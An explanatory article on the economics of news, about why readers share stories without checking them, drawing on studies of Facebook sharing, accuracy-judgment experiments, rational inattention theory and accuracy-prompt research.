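# Inattentive readers and the economics of news: what happens when people engage with stories they do not check

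## What does it mean for a reader not to check?

The economics of news is the study of who produces reports of current events, who pays for them, and how the payment affects what people get to read. One branch of it concerns readers who click on a story, share it or scroll past it without finding out whether it is true. Their clicks and shares help determine which stories earn money and which stories other people see.

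A reader is anyone who comes across a news story and may respond to it. A publisher produces the story or sends it out, and may be a national newspaper, a one-person newsletter or a website that invents its articles. A platform, such as a social network, a search engine or an AI assistant, ranks and distributes stories that others have published. Platforms now reach about as many news readers as publishers do directly. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of roughly 100,000 people online in 48 markets, in which 54% had used social or video networks for news in the previous week, about half had used television, and about half had used news organisations' own sites and apps.

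### A product that is hard to judge

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can inspect a shirt before paying for it. With an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, the buyer learns the quality only by consuming it. With a credence good, such as a car repair, the buyer may remain in doubt even afterwards. *The Value of News* (Flew and Stepnik, 2024) classes news as both an experience good and a credence good. After finishing an article, a reader knows whether it was clear or entertaining, but not whether the minister in the story took the bribe.

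Checking a story is difficult because the reader is distant from the event. Journalists and editors exist to bridge that distance, and a reader who trusts a newspaper can rely on its name without examining each article. Martens, Aguiar and colleagues (2018), in *The digital transformation of news media and the rise of disinformation*, argue that platforms weaken this arrangement because, although editors still control what an article contains, an algorithm chooses which articles reach the reader and mixes trusted publishers with unknown ones. They caution that evidence of a resulting market failure was very limited at the time.

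Readers have some ability to tell true news from false. In a study that Capozza and colleagues review, Angelucci and Prat ran eleven monthly surveys with 15,000 participants in the United States, showing them a true and a fabricated version of major political stories. Participants confidently picked the true version in 47% of cases and the fabricated one in only 3%. In the remaining half, they were unsure. Choosing between two versions side by side is probably easier than judging a single story in a feed, so readers may well be unsure more often when they read news normally.

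### What publishers earn from

Most commercial publishers sell news to readers and sell those readers' attention to advertisers. According to figures that Capozza and colleagues collect, American newspapers took in about $49 billion from advertisers and $11 billion from readers in 2005. By 2022, advertising revenue had fallen below $10 billion, while readers still paid close to $11 billion. The split varies widely among publishers. The New York Times earns around 69% of its revenue from subscriptions and 20% from advertising, whereas many digital outlets rely mainly on advertising.

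A click makes money for a publisher by showing the reader advertisements and by bringing in someone who might later subscribe. Neither depends directly on whether the story is true. Subscriptions do give a publisher some reason to be accurate, since readers who feel misled can cancel, but readers of a credence good may never find out that they were misled. Even a publisher that relies on subscriptions has to look for new subscribers on platforms that rank stories by how much readers respond to them.

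Some publishers want influence more than revenue. A political group or a foreign government may run a news site at a loss to sway opinion. Martens and colleagues note that false news is cheap to produce because its author has no event to investigate. Their examples of producers range from Russian agents seeking influence to Macedonian teenagers who wrote click-bait for advertising income. In what follows, false news means stories presented as news whose central claim fact-checkers have found to be false. The term excludes the slanted selection of true facts, which is much more common.

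Publishers can observe engagement, meaning clicks, shares, likes and viewing time, but none of these shows whether a reader believed the story or looked into it. Researchers who care about accuracy usually measure sharing discernment, the rate at which people share true stories minus the rate at which they share false ones. If a group shares 30% of the true stories it sees and 20% of the false ones, its discernment is 10 percentage points. A second group that shares 8% of true stories and 1% of false ones scores only 7 points, although it shares false stories far less often. Discernment measures how well people sort true stories from false ones, but the two rates have to be examined separately to see how much falsehood gets through.

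### Three ways of not checking

Checking means making an effort to find out whether a story is true, by reading it closely, searching or consulting another source. People who don't check may be doing any of three different things.

The simplest way not to check a story is to leave it unopened, as when a reader shares a post after seeing only its headline and picture in a feed. The reader then misses any warning signs in the text, such as a missing source, an old date or a body that contradicts the headline. But the reader may still have considered whether the story was true, and could have judged it sensibly by recognising the newspaper and finding the headline plausible. Reading the article is not always a check either, since someone who reads all of an invented story may learn only its false claims.

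A different kind of failure is not thinking about accuracy. Readers decide whether to engage with a story without considering whether it is true, though they may care about truth and be able to judge it. This can happen even when they have read every word. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, describe how social media feeds encourage this inattention. People scroll quickly, often to relax, through news mixed with family photographs and cat videos, for which accuracy is irrelevant. Each post also shows how many people liked it and which friends did, so readers think about how others responded before they think about whether the post is true.

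In the remaining case, the reader thinks about a claim but does not verify it. The reader wonders whether the story is true, sees that finding out would take ten minutes, and decides that checking is not worth the time.

Different kinds of not checking respond to different remedies. A reminder about accuracy may help readers who had not thought about it, but it does little for those who had and lacked the time to check. An easier way to verify claims can help readers who are short of time, but not those who never feel the need to check. A button that makes people open an article before sharing it addresses only the failure to open it, unless the pause also prompts them to think about whether the story is true. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting only clicks or only shares.

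### Why attention runs short

Long before social media, economists had explanations for why readers don't check stories. One is that attention is scarce, as Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay on organisations. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reproduces long passages from it. Simon wrote that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". If readers' time is counted as money, they bear most of the cost of information. Simon suggested that friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including their reading time, and the answer usually alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel. Checking takes even more time. A person who meets 100 stories a day and spends three minutes verifying each would need five hours. Nobody can check everything, so the useful question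 is which stories a reader should check.

*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) examines whether being informed is worthwhile at all, using elections as its case. Information is worth acquiring when its expected return exceeds its cost, and the return on political information is the gain from voting for the right party instead of the wrong one. But a single vote almost never decides the outcome. Suppose the better party would be worth $1,000 to a voter and the chance of casting the decisive vote is one in a million. Then voting correctly is worth a tenth of a cent, less than the value of a minute spent reading. Downs concluded that political ignorance is a rational response to life in a large democracy, a condition economists call rational ignorance. Everyone would benefit from a well-informed electorate, but citizens receive that benefit whether or not they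 help produce it, so each leaves the work to others. Downs allowed for exceptions, since some people enjoy being informed and some need information to sway other people's votes. People who share political news might belong to the second group, but Downs also observed that persuaders pass on the facts that favour their side, which gives them more reason to collect useful stories than to verify them.

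In the theory of rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, people choose how much to notice and about what, rather than simply whether to be informed. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) borrows from engineering the idea of a channel that can carry only so much information, and assumes that people's actions can respond to the world only through such a channel. In the version set out in *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a person weighs better decisions against the effort of attention, which is proportional to the uncertainty it removes. That uncertainty can be measured in bits: a story that is as likely to be false as true carries one bit, and a story with a 5% chance of being false carries about 0.29. People in this theory attend more when the stakes rise or attention takes less effort, and they neglect rare events.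 They can also choose what kind of mistake to risk. A reader might look only at the publisher's name, or only for obvious absurdity, and so catch crude falsehoods with little effort but miss plausible ones.

The theory leaves open whether people choose their attention so well. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, ran an experiment that fixed in advance what each feature of an option was worth to participants. They still reacted much more to some features than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable feature greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew the value and could see that the message was redundant. Someone who allocated attention optimally would have had little reason to respond to a message that told them nothing new. The experiment did not use news stories, but its result gives reason not to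 infer people's values directly from their clicks.

### When checking is worth its cost

For example, a reader is about to share a story that has a 5% chance of being false. Sharing a true story is worth 1 to the reader, sharing a false one is worth -2, and sharing nothing is worth 0. Checking lowers the payoff by 0.2 and always reveals whether the story is true.

If the reader shares without checking, the expected payoff is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85. If the reader checks first and shares only a true story, it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.75. Not checking is the better choice. The general rule is that checking pays only when

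chance of falsehood × loss from sharing a falsehood > cost of checking.

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, half the cost of checking. The reader would start to check if the chance of falsehood rose above 10% or the cost fell below 0.1. If checking caught only half of all falsehoods, as it might when news is hard to judge, the chance would have to pass 20%.

The rule applies to a reader who would otherwise share. When more than a third of stories are false, sharing unchecked stories does the reader more harm than good on average, so a reader who does not check does better to share nothing. Checking then helps the reader find true stories worth sharing. It remains worthwhile until 80% of stories are false, when there are too few true ones to justify the effort. This reader therefore doesn't check when very few stories are false or when the great majority are.

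*Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (Danenberg and Fudenberg, 2024) uses payoffs of the same form. Sharing a false story yields 1 − μ, where μ is how much the reader dislikes spreading falsehoods, so a loss of 2 corresponds to μ = 3. A very interesting story brings a bonus whether or not it is true. A bonus of 0.5 would reduce the loss from sharing a falsehood to 1.5, and the reader would start checking only once the chance of falsehood passed about 13%. But a very interesting story is also a reason for suspicion, because Danenberg and Fudenberg assume that false stories are more likely than true ones to seem very interesting. Their full model lets the reader choose any degree of attention and follows how those choices change the mix of stories on the platform.

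The loss of 2 in the example is the reader's own, perhaps embarrassment or a bad conscience. Suppose that each shared falsehood also does harm worth 4 to the people who see it. The total loss is then 6, and checking would save 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 on average. That is more than its cost of 0.2, so checking would be worthwhile for everybody taken together, though still not for the person who has to do it. This is Downs's problem of shared benefits in another setting. The example also assumes that the reader estimates the odds and weighs them before deciding not to verify, so it does not cover somebody to whom the question never occurred.

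### Three explanations of why people share falsehoods

Researchers usually give three possible reasons why people share false stories. On the confusion account, people mistake the stories for true ones. On the preference account, people know the stories are false, or do not mind if they are, and share them because they care more about something else, such as helping their party or amusing their friends. On the inattention account, which Pennycook and Rand defend, people could tell that a story is false and would not want to spread it, but they share it without considering whether it is true.

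The reader in the worked example fits none of these categories neatly. This person cares about truth and has thought about it, does not know whether the story is false, and has concluded that finding out is not worth the trouble. An experiment that sorts every shared falsehood into confusion, preference or inattention would most likely classify this reader as confused, although an easier check would have changed the decision.

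## How often do people read or check the news they engage with?

Platforms log clicks and shares separately, so they can observe whether a reader opened a story before sharing it. The largest body of evidence on unread news comes from Facebook, which gave approved researchers data on how many people saw, clicked on and shared each of tens of millions of web links.

### Sharing without clicking

Most people who see a link on Facebook don't open it. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner (2021), in *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, calculated that Americans clicked on the average link about 6% of the time they saw it. The rate was 8–9% for links to low-quality news sites and for links that fact-checkers had rated false. The higher rate may only mean that news draws more clicks than the other pages people post.

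Sundar, Snyder and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of shares, the person sharing had not clicked on the link.

For each link, Facebook counts how many different people saw a post containing it, how many clicked on it, how many shared it and how many shared it without clicking. According to Facebook's *Private environment data tables*, sharing covers both putting a link in a new post and passing on somebody else's post. Facebook adds random noise to the counts so that researchers cannot trace what any individual did. Eugene Cho Snyder, the study's second author, explains in NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles* that the noise distorts popular links less, so the team relied on links with more than 2,395 shares to describe broad patterns.

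Publishers had seen this pattern years earlier. *Characterizing the Life Cycle of Online News Stories Using Social Media Reactions* (2013) describes an Al Jazeera English story from October 2012, headlined "Pakistan's Malala now able to stand in UK", about the schoolgirl whom a Taliban gunman had shot that month. The story drew unusually many Facebook shares but comparatively few visits to the website. Readers could learn the news from the post itself.

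Bailey and colleagues' earlier count from the same Facebook data was much lower than 75%. They found that 42% of shares of the average American link came from people who had not clicked on it. Most of the gap probably comes from how they read the columns. They took Facebook's "shares" column to contain only people who had clicked, so they added it to the column of shares without clicks to get the total. Out of every 100 shares, that gave 58 with a click and 42 without. According to Facebook's own description, the "shares" column includes everyone who shared the link. If that is right, the 42 are already included in the 58, and the proportion is 42/58, or about 72%.

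Both studies cover only links that at least 100 people had shared publicly. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) used a panel of Americans whose web visits the research firm Nielsen recorded. It checked which of the links they clicked on Facebook in December 2018 appeared in Facebook's data. The data included 84% of the links to sites with a reputation for fake, deceptive or hyperpartisan news, 50% of the links to other news sites and 23% of the rest. The data therefore contain too many links of the kind that people like to share publicly. These links also attract many shares for each click, so 75% probably overstates how often people share links of all kinds without opening them.

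### Politics and false links

Facebook sorts Americans into five groups, from very liberal to very conservative, according to the pages they follow. Sundar and colleagues placed political links on a similar scale by which groups shared them most. Links at either extreme got more unclicked shares (shares by people who had not clicked the link) than neutral ones. Partisans on both sides also made more unclicked shares than neutral readers did, especially of links that matched their politics. Liberals made most of the unclicked shares of political links in 2017 and 2018, and very conservative readers made the most in 2020.

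These comparisons use the number of unclicked shares, so a group that shares more links will have more of them even if it opens links as often as everyone else. The University of Florida's *Spreading Misinformation with Careless Sharing*, a summary from a co-author's university, reports that more than three-quarters of shares were unclicked, whatever people's politics. Partisanship therefore seems to increase the number of unread shares more than the chance that any one share is unread.

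Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated 2,969 of the links false. According to a Penn State news release, people shared these links without clicking on them over 41 million times, or nearly 14,000 times per link. Conservatives made 76.94% of those shares and liberals 14.25%. These are percentages of all unclicked shares of false links, so they do not show how often either group shared false stories without opening them. Between 76% and 82% of the false links came from conservative news sites, so the split among sharers roughly matches the split among sites. Fact-checkers had also examined only a small portion of the posts, and Snyder urged caution in interpreting this result.

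It is less clear whether people open false stories less often than true ones before sharing them. *Study finds 75% of Facebook shares are made without reading the content* (Dolan, 2024) reports that they do. Bailey and colleagues found almost no difference. By their method, 40% of shares of false links were made without a click, compared with 42% for all links. Their data had a serious gap, because Facebook had accidentally left out the half of Americans whose political leaning it could not estimate. Still, their result gives little reason to think that false stories spread because people open them unusually rarely.

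### What an unclicked share can mean

A person who has not clicked on a link may still have read the story. Someone who reads an article on a newspaper's own site and pastes the address into Facebook may never click on it there. Others may know the story from television or be sharing something they read last week. Facebook also mentions organised campaigns in its description of the data, whose members post links to spread them.

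The data do not show how many people read the story some other way, but if 75% of shares are unclicked, a third of the people who shared without clicking would need to have read it elsewhere to bring unread sharing down to 50%. Clicks can also overstate reading, since a person who opens an article and closes it two seconds later counts as having clicked. AI summaries have made clicks an even worse measure of reading, because people can now learn what an article contains without visiting it.

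Someone who shares the headline about Malala without opening the article still passes on a true story accurately. When a story is false, the false claim is often in the headline, so it matters whether the reader can recognise it from the headline alone.

### How well people judge when asked

Experiments suggest that most people can tell true news from false fairly well when a researcher asks them to. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, by Pfänder and Altay, combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In a typical experiment, participants see about twenty news items, usually headlines, some true and some that fact-checkers have rated false, and judge how accurate each one is.

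With all the scales converted to run from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.60 for true stories and 0.36 for false ones. Pfänder and Altay's main estimate of the gap, which takes account of the size of each study, is d = 1.12, meaning that the two averages differ by 1.12 times the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of a true story will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a false one about 79% of the time. True stories had the higher average rating in 298 of 303 comparisons. Where Pfänder and Altay had each person's answers, about 80% of participants rated true stories higher on average, and about 12% rated false stories higher.

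On a scale where 0 is false and 1 is true, participants rated true stories 0.40 too low on average and false stories 0.36 too high, so they leaned towards scepticism (d = 0.32). Political loyalty had little effect on how well they told true from false, but it made them doubt stories that went against their side, whether true or false.

The stories in these experiments may be easier to judge than those in people's feeds. Most of the false ones came from fact-checking sites such as Snopes, which tend to cover claims that someone already found suspicious. For three of the research articles, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as news sites published them, and had both participants and fact-checkers rate them soon afterwards. The 10,170 American participants in those experiments were worse at telling true from false and leaned towards believing what they saw. The general scepticism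 may therefore result partly from which stories researchers chose.

Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, tested whether Americans recognise the main political news of the month. For each quiz, a panel of journalists picked the three most important Reuters stories about federal politics. Participants saw short statements of these stories mixed with three false ones, taken from Snopes or made up by the journalists, and earned money for picking out the true ones.

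Angelucci and Prat estimated from the answers that 82% of people would choose correctly if they had to pick between one true and one false story. The figures given earlier, 47% confidently right and 3% confidently wrong, count only people who would give their choice odds of at least 9 to 1. Lowering the threshold to 3 to 1 raises those figures to 66% and 8%, and cuts the unsure group from half to 26%.

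Here too, party mattered little. Partisans were about 2 percentage points more likely to choose a true story that flattered their party than one that embarrassed it. Older, richer, college-educated white men were 18 points more likely to choose the true story than people with the opposite characteristics. The chance of choosing the true story also fell by 2–3 points for each month since the news, which suggests that the quiz partly measures memory. Memory helps little with a story that broke an hour ago, and Angelucci and Prat did not test less important news.

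### Judging and scrolling

People can do well in these experiments and still share false stories carelessly. Participants are asked whether stories are accurate, which doesn't happen in a feed. The question makes them think about accuracy, and Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that it may improve participants' performance.

Suppose that a reader who thinks about accuracy believes 75% of true stories and 25% of false ones, and shares 20% of the stories they believe and 2% of the rest. The reader then shares 15.5% of true stories and 6.5% of false ones. The gap between these rates, called sharing discernment, is 9 percentage points. If the same reader thinks about accuracy for only one story in five and shares 12% of the others regardless of whether they are true, they share 12.7% of true stories and 10.9% of false ones, and discernment falls to 1.8 points. The reader can still judge accuracy as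 well as before, and would get the same score in an experiment that asked about it. To find out whether real readers behave this way, researchers have to compare what people believe with what they choose to share.

Quizzes also present a different mix of stories than people encounter online. Half of the statements in Angelucci and Prat's quizzes were false, and participants knew it. In the Nielsen panel that Allen and colleagues used, only 2.5% of clicks from Facebook went to sites on their list of fake and hyperpartisan sources. Someone taking a quiz has good reason to doubt every statement, but a person scrolling through mostly genuine posts would usually waste effort by doing so.

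Share counts also leave out everyone who didn't share. If a million people see a false story and 2% of them share it, the count is 20,000. Many of the other 980,000 may have recognised the story as false. A small minority can therefore spread a great deal of false news on a platform even if people judge news well on average in a survey.

### How little political news people see

Most people also spend very little time on political news on their phones. In *Digital News Consumption*, Aridor, Dekel and colleagues (2026) studied several thousand Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used an app that recorded each time any of more than 500 election words and politicians' names appeared on the phone's screen, whether in an email, a video or a social media post (Kellogg Insight, *Political news not in my feed*).

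Capozza and colleagues found that the median participant saw election content for 21 seconds a day, and saw almost ten times as much of sports and entertainment celebrities as of politicians. People at the 90th percentile saw more than 50 times as much election content as those at the 10th. News apps supplied less than 1% of people's exposure to news, while social media supplied over 30 times as much. Most of the little political news that people saw therefore reached them in feeds, where a familiar newspaper's name is less of a guide.

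The method counts words on a screen whether or not anyone read them, and it can miss political material that uses none of the listed words. PsyPost's *Most political content on smartphones appears in brief fleeting bursts* describes another study, which found political content in slightly under 2% of screenshots. Its participants averaged 4.6 hours of screen time a day, so 2% comes to about five minutes. A few heavy users pull up that five-minute average, and many participants saw only a few seconds of political content a day.

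In the study by Aridor and colleagues, three minutes spent checking a single story would be more than eight times as long as the median participant spent on election news in a whole day. It would not be surprising if they didn't check. People near the top of the range see far more election news, so they have more occasions to check stories and, presumably, to share them.

### Does checking work?

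Nieman Lab notes that advocates of media literacy often tell people who doubt a story to open new tabs and look for confirmation or debunking instead of scrolling on. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* and found that searching can make misinformation seem more believable.

Researchers had 3,006 people rate the accuracy of recently published news stories and encouraged some of them to search online first. Those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, and four further experiments gave consistent results. The 19% is a relative increase, so if 30 out of every 100 people would believe a false story without the encouragement, about 36 would believe it with the encouragement. If some people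 ignored the encouragement, the effect of actually searching was larger.

The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. A search for a false story can turn up other sites that repeat it, and a reader may mistake the repetition for confirmation. The risk is probably greatest when the story is new and fact-checkers have not yet written about it.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, but the evidence was inconsistent for true stories from mainstream sources. So searching seems to have made stories from doubtful sites more believable in general, without making people much better at telling which were true. People who go straight to a fact-checking site, or who know which search results to trust, may do better than participants who searched because a researcher suggested it.

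An unreliable check can leave a reader worse off. In the earlier example, sharing a true story was worth 1 to the reader and sharing a false one was worth −2. Suppose the reader shares every story that seems true, and a search raises the chance of believing a story from a doubtful site by six percentage points, whether it is true or false. The search then gains the reader an average of 0.06 for each true story and loses 0.12 for each false one. Even if searching took no effort, it would benefit the reader only if more than two-thirds of the stories on such sites were true.

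## Do people share falsehoods because they are not thinking about accuracy?

*Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people share stories that they would recognise as false. The researchers showed the same 36 headlines to two groups, and asked one group which were accurate and the other which they would share. The participants were about 1,000 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All of them used Facebook or Twitter and said they would consider sharing political content. Each headline came with the picture and opening sentence that would appear in a feed. Half the headlines were true and half were fabrications that Snopes had debunked. Each half had equal numbers of headlines favouring Democrats and Republicans.

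### Judging one way, sharing another

Participants who judged accuracy called true headlines accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones. Whether a headline suited their politics made a difference of 10.1 points. Among participants who decided what to share, political fit mattered more than truth, shifting their answers by 19.3 points compared with 5.9 for truth.

The mismatch was clearest for false headlines that suited the participant's politics. The accuracy group rated these accurate 18.2% of the time, but the sharing group would consider sharing them 37.4% of the time. For example, only 15.7% of Republicans rated the headline "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests" accurate, but 51.1% said they would consider sharing it.

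Confusion cannot explain all of this sharing. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the sharing group would presumably have rated about 18% of the false headlines accurate if asked. Even if people wanted to share every false headline they believed, that would account for less than half of the 37.4%. The rest must come from people who would have called the headline inaccurate.

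This experiment, Study 1 of seven, does not show whether those people did not care that the headline was false or did not think about whether it was. When the researchers asked afterwards how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important", although the average fell between "moderately" and "very". In Study 2, a separate sample of 401 Americans, who had not just chosen headlines to share, rated accuracy as more important than whether content was surprising, interesting, funny or in line with their politics. People tend to describe themselves generously, so these answers are weak evidence. How people behave once something makes them think about accuracy is more informative.

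### A model of limited attention

In the supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook and colleagues write the inattention account as a formula. A story has several features, such as how false it seems, how well it suits the reader's politics and how funny it is. The reader gives each feature a fixed weight. Each feature also has a switch, which is 1 if the reader thinks about that feature while deciding and 0 if not. With these three features, the value of sharing a story is

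U = −a₁β₁F + a₂β₂P + a₃β₃H

F runs from 0, for a story that seems entirely true, to 1, for one that seems entirely false. P and H measure political fit and humour on the same scale. The weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ measure how much the reader dislikes spreading falsehoods, likes spreading politically agreeable stories and likes spreading funny ones. The switches are a₁, a₂ and a₃. In the simplest version, the reader shares the story whenever U is above zero.

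In standard economic models of choice, people weigh everything they care about, so a₁, a₂ and a₃ would all equal 1. In this model, a reader can consider only two of the three features at once, so a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 2. The situation largely determines which two. In a feed full of jokes and political argument, the reader will often leave out accuracy.

An invented story that flatters the reader's party might have F = 0.9, P = 0.9 and H = 0.5. One reader cares a little more about accuracy (β₁ = 1) than politics (β₂ = 0.8), and less about humour (β₃ = 0.3). Another has the same tastes in politics and humour but hardly minds spreading falsehoods (β₁ = 0.1).

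| Features the reader considers | Reader who cares about accuracy | Reader who hardly cares |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and humour (accuracy off) | 0.72 + 0.15 = 0.87: shares | 0.72 + 0.15 = 0.87: shares |
| Accuracy and politics | −0.90 + 0.72 = −0.18: does not share | −0.09 + 0.72 = 0.63: shares |
| Accuracy and humour | −0.90 + 0.15 = −0.75: does not share | −0.09 + 0.15 = 0.06: shares |

When neither reader is thinking about accuracy, they share the same stories, so their sharing doesn't show which of them cares about it. When both are thinking about accuracy, the one who cares stops sharing the story and the other continues. If the caring reader thinks about accuracy in 40% of decisions, they will share stories like this one 60% of the time. Raising the 40% to 60% would reduce their sharing to 40%, while the other reader would still share every time. Accuracy prompts, which are short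 messages or questions that make people think about accuracy before they decide what to share, are based on this reasoning.

In this formula, accuracy affects the value of sharing only by lowering it for false stories. Thinking about accuracy can therefore stop a reader from sharing a false story, but it gives no new reason to share a true one.

Pennycook and colleagues fitted the model to two of their survey experiments with accuracy prompts, using a version in which a higher U makes sharing more likely rather than certain. In the best fit, participants gave political alignment no more weight than accuracy, and humour much less. Without a prompt, they considered accuracy in an estimated 40% of decisions in one experiment and 60% in the other. The model's predictions of people's willingness to share each headline correlated with their answers at 0.86 and 0.80. Versions in which people considered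 only one feature at a time, or all of them in varying degrees, fitted less well.

The fit supports the claim that people usually care about accuracy, but it is a less reliable measure of how often they think about it. When the researchers let people's tastes influence what they attended to, the model fitted the data equally well, but the estimated chance of considering accuracy in the first experiment dropped from 40% to 7%. The method also finds one set of weights for the average participant, so it could miss a small group who enjoy spreading falsehoods.

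The estimates also assume that prompts change which considerations people attend to, but not how much they care about each one. In support of this, participants who had received a prompt rated the importance of sharing accurate news no higher than others did. But a prompt could still make people worry more about looking foolish without changing how they answer a general question about their values.

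### The 51, 33 and 16

Study 6 tested more directly how much of the sharing of false headlines was due to inattention, confusion or preference. Its main analysis covered 398 Americans from Mechanical Turk who would consider sharing political content. They saw 24 headlines, half of them false. A control group said only how likely they were to share each one. The others rated each headline's accuracy before saying how likely they were to share it, so they had to think about accuracy every time.

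Let C be the fraction of false headlines that the control group was likely to share, and T the fraction for the group that rated accuracy first. Then

inattention = (C − T) / C

confusion = (T / C) × the proportion of the headlines in T that people rated accurate

preference = (T / C) × the proportion of the headlines in T that people rated inaccurate

For every 100 false headlines that the control group intended to share, the accuracy-first group intended to share about 49. The difference of 51 is the estimated number shared because of inattention. Of the remaining 49, people believed 33, which count as confusion, and judged 16 to be false but wanted to share them anyway, which count as preference.

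The margins of error are wide, running from 38 to 62 percent for inattention, 25 to 42 for confusion and 11 to 22 for preference. Preference is clearly the smallest, but inattention's lead over confusion could be due to chance. Pennycook and colleagues had preregistered a simpler test and thought of this breakdown only after running the experiment. Their two rounds of data collection gave very similar splits, which makes a fluke less likely.

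Liu (2025), in *Can shifting attention to accuracy reduce misinformation on social media?*, repeated this research in China, using three survey experiments on COVID-19 claims with 1,319 participants. As in the United States, people distinguished true claims from false ones much less well when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy. Inattention accounted for more than 37% of the sharing of false claims.

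Both estimates depend on which falsehoods the researchers chose. Most people will reject an absurd story as soon as they think about it, so inattention will explain most of the sharing. A plausible story will still fool people who think hard, so more of the sharing will count as confusion. The false headlines in Study 6 came from Snopes, which tends to select claims that someone already found suspicious. The inattention figure would probably be lower for a typical misleading story in a feed.

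### What the subtraction assumes

Participants in these experiments said what they would share but did not actually share anything. Pennycook and colleagues defend this method by citing earlier work in which the headlines people said they would share were also shared more often on Twitter. That work shows that surveys can rank headlines by popularity, but not that people would share as much as they say.

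In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*, Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) measured actual sharing. During the 2022 midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 American Twitter users four political tweets, two true and two false, and offered them the chance to retweet one. In the group that faced no intervention, 57.7% chose a tweet to share, but only 11.3% completed the extra steps to post it on their account. Because about four out of five people who chose a tweet did not post it, estimates based on survey answers will probably overstate how much falsehood people spread.

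The gap between belief and sharing appeared in this more realistic setting. On average, participants gave the false tweets a 36% chance of being true and the true tweets 77%. Yet 28.0% chose to share a false tweet and 29.7% a true one. With only four tweets, the sharing rates depend heavily on the particular stories: 23% of participants chose to share a true tweet about student debt relief, but less than 7% chose a true one about school bathrooms.

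The subtraction also assumes that asking about accuracy affects only attention. But people who have just told a researcher that a headline is false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, though they might knowingly share it in ordinary life. The subtraction would then count a preference for falsehood as inattention. In other experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, a single accuracy question about an unrelated headline, presented as part of a different study, lowered people's willingness to share false headlines by just under a fifth. Participants had little reason to feel bound by that answer, so some of the effect must come from something other than a wish to look consistent. The fall in Study 6 was much larger, though, and these experiments do not show how much of the difference came from stronger attention and how much from pressure to look consistent.

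Effort also affects sharing. Guriev and colleagues asked one group to rate the tweets' truth and political slant before choosing whether to share. Sharing of false tweets fell by 14.1 points, or about half, close to the 51% in Study 6. They estimate that the work of rating the tweets lowered the chance of sharing anything by 14.7 points, about a quarter of the 57.7% who would otherwise have shared. If that work deterred sharers of true and false tweets equally, it would have reduced false sharing by about 7 points, half of the total fall. Sharing of true tweets did not fall, apparently because people who had thought about accuracy shifted towards sharing them, which offset the loss.

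If effort also explained half the fall in Study 6, inattention would account for only about 25 of every 100 intended shares. Effort probably explains less than that, because clicking on a four-point scale is easier than estimating a probability for a cash bonus, as participants did in the Twitter experiment. But some people in Study 6 may have clicked through the accuracy question without thinking, which would make the estimate of inattention too low. The researchers kept careless participants in the data to avoid biasing the comparison. On balance, 51 looks like a high estimate of inattention and 16 a low estimate of preference.

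It is also unclear whether readers who are not thinking about accuracy have no opinion about a headline or assume by default that it is true, a question Pennycook and colleagues leave open. If they assume it is true, inattention is a brief kind of confusion, and asking about accuracy makes them reconsider a belief they already held.

### Politics and reputation

Political fit affects sharing more than truth does, and many researchers conclude from this that people share falsehoods to help their side or hurt the other. The fitted weights and the figure of 16 are evidence against a simple version of this view. If partisans valued politics far above truth, thinking about accuracy would hardly change what they shared. But politics could still influence sharing by taking up people's attention and leaving little for accuracy, so the finding that partisans share what suits them does not distinguish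 the preference account from the inattention account.

Partisans might also talk themselves into believing a story they have decided to share. In the Twitter experiment, some participants rated the tweets before choosing what to share and others afterwards. If people justified their choices this way, those who rated the tweets afterwards would have found the ones they shared more believable. Guriev and colleagues found no such difference in perceived truth.

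They also used the experiment to estimate why people share political news. In their model, people who share a story have three motives. They want to seem well informed, to win others over to their political view, and to show which side they are on. Apart from a constant for each tweet, the value of sharing is

V = α₁ × perceived truth + α₂ × political fit + α₃ × (perceived truth × political fit)

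Reputation makes α₁ positive, since an audience that recognises a falsehood will think less of whoever shared it. The two political motives, persuading others and showing loyalty, both make α₂ positive but have opposite effects on α₃. A believable story is more persuasive, so the wish to persuade makes political fit count for more when the story seems true. Sharing a dubious story is better proof of loyalty, because only a committed supporter would risk it, so the wish to show loyalty makes political fit count for more when the story seems false.

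All three coefficients were positive. People preferred stories that seemed true and stories that suited their politics, and were especially drawn to stories that did both. This suggests that persuading others matters more than displaying loyalty, and that reputation is a strong reason to avoid falsehoods. Asking people to rate tweets first, or reminding them that false news was circulating, affected what they shared mainly by making reputation matter more relative to persuasion, and hardly at all by changing their beliefs. The two measures also added different amounts of effort.

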